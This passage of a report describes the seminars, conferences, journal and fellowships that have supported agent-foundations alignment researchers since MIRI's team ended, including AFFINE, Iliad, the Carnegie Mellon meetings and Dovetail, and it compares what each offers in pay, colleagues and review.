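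AFFINE argues that alignment still lacks the concepts needed to state its central problems properly. Most training programmes expect results within months, and the only reliable way to produce them that fast is to accept someone else's framing of a problem. Newcomers who might have done foundational work therefore move to easier questions. AFFINE wanted to give them a month in which nobody would judge them on their output.

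Progress in AI is part of the case for this kind of training. Models are getting very good at problems that are precisely stated and have easily checked answers. Demski reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him, after which he felt he could keep making progress in a new way. AFFINE expects AI to improve more slowly at finding the right questions, and points out that people have trouble judging intellectual work they could not do themselves. People who understand the problem deeply would then be the scarce resource.

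GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's theorem fits the first part of this argument, since Kosoy and Pathak had already stated the problem precisely. The second part is a forecast. Even if it is right, the people best placed to judge the machines' work would be those who have spent years on the subject, and a month is a short time to catch up with them.

### Thirty people teaching one another

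The seminar had thirty participants, most with a scientific or technical background. There were too few good mentors to guide each of them closely, and AFFINE worried that pupils who follow a mentor do not learn to set their own direction. Participants therefore did much of the teaching. They used an app built for the seminar, where anyone could volunteer to explain a topic and anyone who wanted to learn it could arrange a session. AFFINE expected both people to benefit, because explaining an idea forces the teacher to reorganise it.

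According to AFFINE, each week had four days of talks and workshops and two days of field-related sessions that the participants organised. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Linda Linsefors, one of the former MIRI interns whose ideas were behind Demski's third theorem. Some mentors visited only briefly. In AFFINE's composite account of a typical day, Demski speaks by video link about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it.

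The participants were told that nobody would judge their output, but they did not believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them directly to look for ambitious theory and to avoid anything they could make significant progress on in a month.

Some participants wanted careers in governance or public communication instead of research. AFFINE first saw this as a flaw in its selection, but changed its mind when these participants reported that the seminar had helped them more than events about governance. It now intends to invite such people deliberately. This would widen the audience for agent foundations, but not all thirty participants are recruits to the research.

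### What the ratings measure

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8, and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 other people from the seminar.

These figures show that participants enjoyed the month and thought it useful. They are weak evidence that it made anyone a better researcher, because there was no comparison group and nobody can report a long-term effect after one month. Participants may also have been reluctant to give the organisers a low mark after a month in a country house with new friends. The number of lasting contacts is more informative, because isolated theorists need people to talk to, though many of these contacts may never lead to joint work.

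AFFINE warned against focusing too much on the numbers and admitted that it could not measure its main aim, which was to get people to think without worrying about results. It also said it had made mistakes. Next time it wants to explain its purpose from the start, introduce the hardest problems early, schedule fewer activities and assign each participant a mentor as a point of contact.

The organisers plan a second seminar. In their account of the first, they hoped to hold it as early as the end of 2026, but in a funding request on Manifund they gave January. They also want to start a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that supports several research organisations, which would return AFFINE to something like its original purpose. For now its funding is modest. Its Manifund page records $10,000 for preparing an event, and the core team asked donors for enough to pay themselves the minimum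 wage for two months.

### The Iliad conferences

Iliad began independently of the team's departure. Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *Announcing ILIAD* on 5 June 2024, while the researchers were still at MIRI. Iliad has since become the largest regular meeting for mathematical work on alignment that former MIRI researchers are known to attend.

About 120 people attended the first conference, held in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. A second followed from 25 to 29 August 2025. For the third, from 3 to 7 August 2026, the organisers planned for 150 to 200 people, according to *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*. Tickets are free, and people who cannot afford the journey can apply for help with travel and accommodation. Participants propose and lead their own sessions, so a researcher can present an unfinished proof without first persuading a committee that the result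 matters.

Agent foundations is only one of the subjects. Others include singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and methods for getting AI systems to expose one another's errors in debate. This breadth gives theorists a chance to hear from mathematicians with different tools, which a small team at one institute could not offer. It also means many people there do not work on the problems the MIRI team left unfinished.

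Several people from MIRI's past have been involved in Iliad. Kosoy and Garrabrant were confirmed speakers for 2024, and the organisers also expected Garrabrant in 2025. They listed Critch for 2025 too, on a page that Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* preserves. Those lists predate the conferences, so they do not prove that everyone came. Demski wrote a paper for each of the first two conferences, which is firmer evidence that Iliad is useful to a researcher who has lost an employer.

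The Iliad Project, which runs the series, is a nonprofit for research in alignment theory that has also moved into training. Gietelink Oldenziel announced three new groups of fellows, arguing that little time remains before AI becomes dangerous, so new people should join the field as soon as possible. MIRI's leadership had given the same belief as a reason to stop supporting theorists. The two conclusions can be compatible if Iliad's fellows work on faster projects, but a newcomer to agent foundations may need years to contribute.

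### A place to publish abstract work

Researchers outside a university also need somewhere to publish. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, academics often find alignment research sloppy and uninformed by earlier work, while alignment researchers find academic publishing slow and too cautious to address the hard problems. Machine-learning conferences now accept a lot of safety research but favour work that experiments can test soon. Abstract work on agents has therefore mostly appeared on internet forums, where researchers get comments within hours but can't be sure anyone has read the proofs.

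The first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The organisers were satisfied with the quality but not with the process, which took more than eight months. They had asked each submitter to review two other papers, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard.

For the second issue they designed a different system and aimed to finish reviews within two months:

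- Submissions are public during the review, and anyone may send the editor an unsolicited report.
- The reviewers discuss the paper privately with the author, and can remain anonymous.
- One reviewer writes a second abstract for each accepted paper, describing what a reader should know before deciding whether to read it.
- A useful review earns about $200, an outstanding one about $400, and the extra abstract another $100.

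The second abstract is the most valuable of these changes for a subject like agent foundations. Journal readers normally learn only that a paper passed review. In a second abstract, a reviewer can explain that a theorem about tiling is correct but rests on an assumption that makes it nearly irrelevant to real machines. Editors can also accept papers on unusual topics without pretending that the reviewers were certain about them.

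The payments are less likely to change much. $200 would buy at most two hours of Demski's time at his own estimate of his market rate, and checking a long proof usually takes longer. The scheme still relies mainly on people who want to read the paper. Whether the second issue met its two-month target is unconfirmed.

Even the slow first issue opened research to more outside criticism than MIRI's years of private work had. But reviewers see a paper only once it is finished, so they cannot replace a colleague who spots an error in the first week.

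### The meetings at Carnegie Mellon

A smaller series of meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh stays closer to MIRI's old subjects. The organisers of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited between 30 and 40 people for 3 to 7 March 2025. Their topics included embedded agency, updateless decision theory, logical inductors, Kosoy's infra-Bayesian learning theory, and how an agent should understand its goals when its picture of the world changes. MIRI's 2014 agenda had illustrated this last problem with a machine that makes diamond.

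This series also began before the team ended, since one person who planned to attend remembered an earlier conference in 2023. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, invited about 35 people to the third conference, from 2 to 6 March 2026. By then Iliad was running the conference. The proposed programme again covered decision theory and logical induction, along with causality and how an agent with limited computing power can do as well as possible.

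Researchers can discuss a half-finished argument better among 35 specialists than at a conference of 150 people with mixed interests. The 2025 meeting was free and provided meals, but it did not cover travel or accommodation. An institute would normally pay these costs for its staff, whereas an independent researcher from California had to pay for a flight and most of a week in Pittsburgh. It is unconfirmed which former members of the team attended either meeting.

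### Dovetail

Dovetail is the only one of these groups known to offer up to a year of paid, full-time work on agent foundations. Alex Altair leads it with Alfred Harwood. Dovetail describes Altair as a former MIRI fellow, though his dates there are unconfirmed. He has kept part of MIRI's original purpose. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail says it wants to "deconfuse" researchers about AI and turn the informal arguments that AI threatens humanity into mathematics. People might be able to use precise arguments to distinguish dangerous designs from safe ones, whereas the informal arguments mostly support not building powerful AI.

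The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British body that also supported CORAL, gave Dovetail a grant in 2025. Dovetail then advertised ten-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics, some of which it might extend to a full year. The fellowships were open to undergraduates as well as experienced mathematicians, and Dovetail expected to have four to six people besides its two leaders. One fellow who began that November has been extending earlier results about which agents must contain a model of the world.

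Altair once led a project of about three months at AI Safety Camp, the programme through which Demski found his collaborators, and felt that the group spent most of it getting up to speed. He then ran a paid fellowship for people who were more committed to agent foundations, but wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that essentially the same thing happened.

If preparation takes most of three months, a ten-week fellowship will rarely produce new research unless the fellow arrives well prepared. The option of a full year therefore matters more than the number of places. Altair's experience also suggests that AFFINE could expect little from a single month, even with excellent participants. AFFINE's organisers seem to have accepted this, since they told participants not to attempt anything they could finish.

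### What an employer supplied

A researcher at MIRI had a salary, colleagues, people who could criticise an idea, and some chance of working with new recruits. The groups that came afterwards divide these among themselves:

| Group | Pay | Colleagues | Criticism | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE | two small grants, recipients unconfirmed | one month in 2026 | discussion at the seminar | thirty participants, some interested in governance |
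| Iliad | help with conference travel | about a week each summer | discussion and paid reviews | fellowships |
| Carnegie Mellon meetings | none | five days in 2025 and in 2026 | discussion among specialists | few places |
| Dovetail | fellows, for ten weeks to a year | a group of six to eight | within the group | its main activity |

Someone who attended both Iliad and the Carnegie Mellon meeting in 2025 spent ten days with other theorists. MIRI could offer its researchers that much time together every two weeks, although Taylor's account suggests that they could not always discuss their work when MIRI was at its most secretive. These events are better for introducing researchers than for keeping them together. Demski's weekly meetings with his collaborators and Kosoy's long partnership with Appel are closer to what the MIRI team had, but the researchers arranged these themselves.

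Pay remains the largest gap in what these groups offer. Dovetail pays people who are learning the subject, but no group is confirmed to employ a former member of the MIRI team. Demski, who is listed as a research scientist at AFFINE, would be an exception if the post is paid. Established researchers still depend on donors who choose which individuals to fund, and they can lose their income at short notice if a donor changes their mind.

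MIRI held reserves of about two years' spending, so its staff did not immediately lose their salaries if a grant application was rejected. Demski had much less to fall back on when SFF turned him down. An umbrella organisation could offer researchers similar protection only if it raised enough money to build reserves, which is harder than finding a charity to process each researcher's grant.
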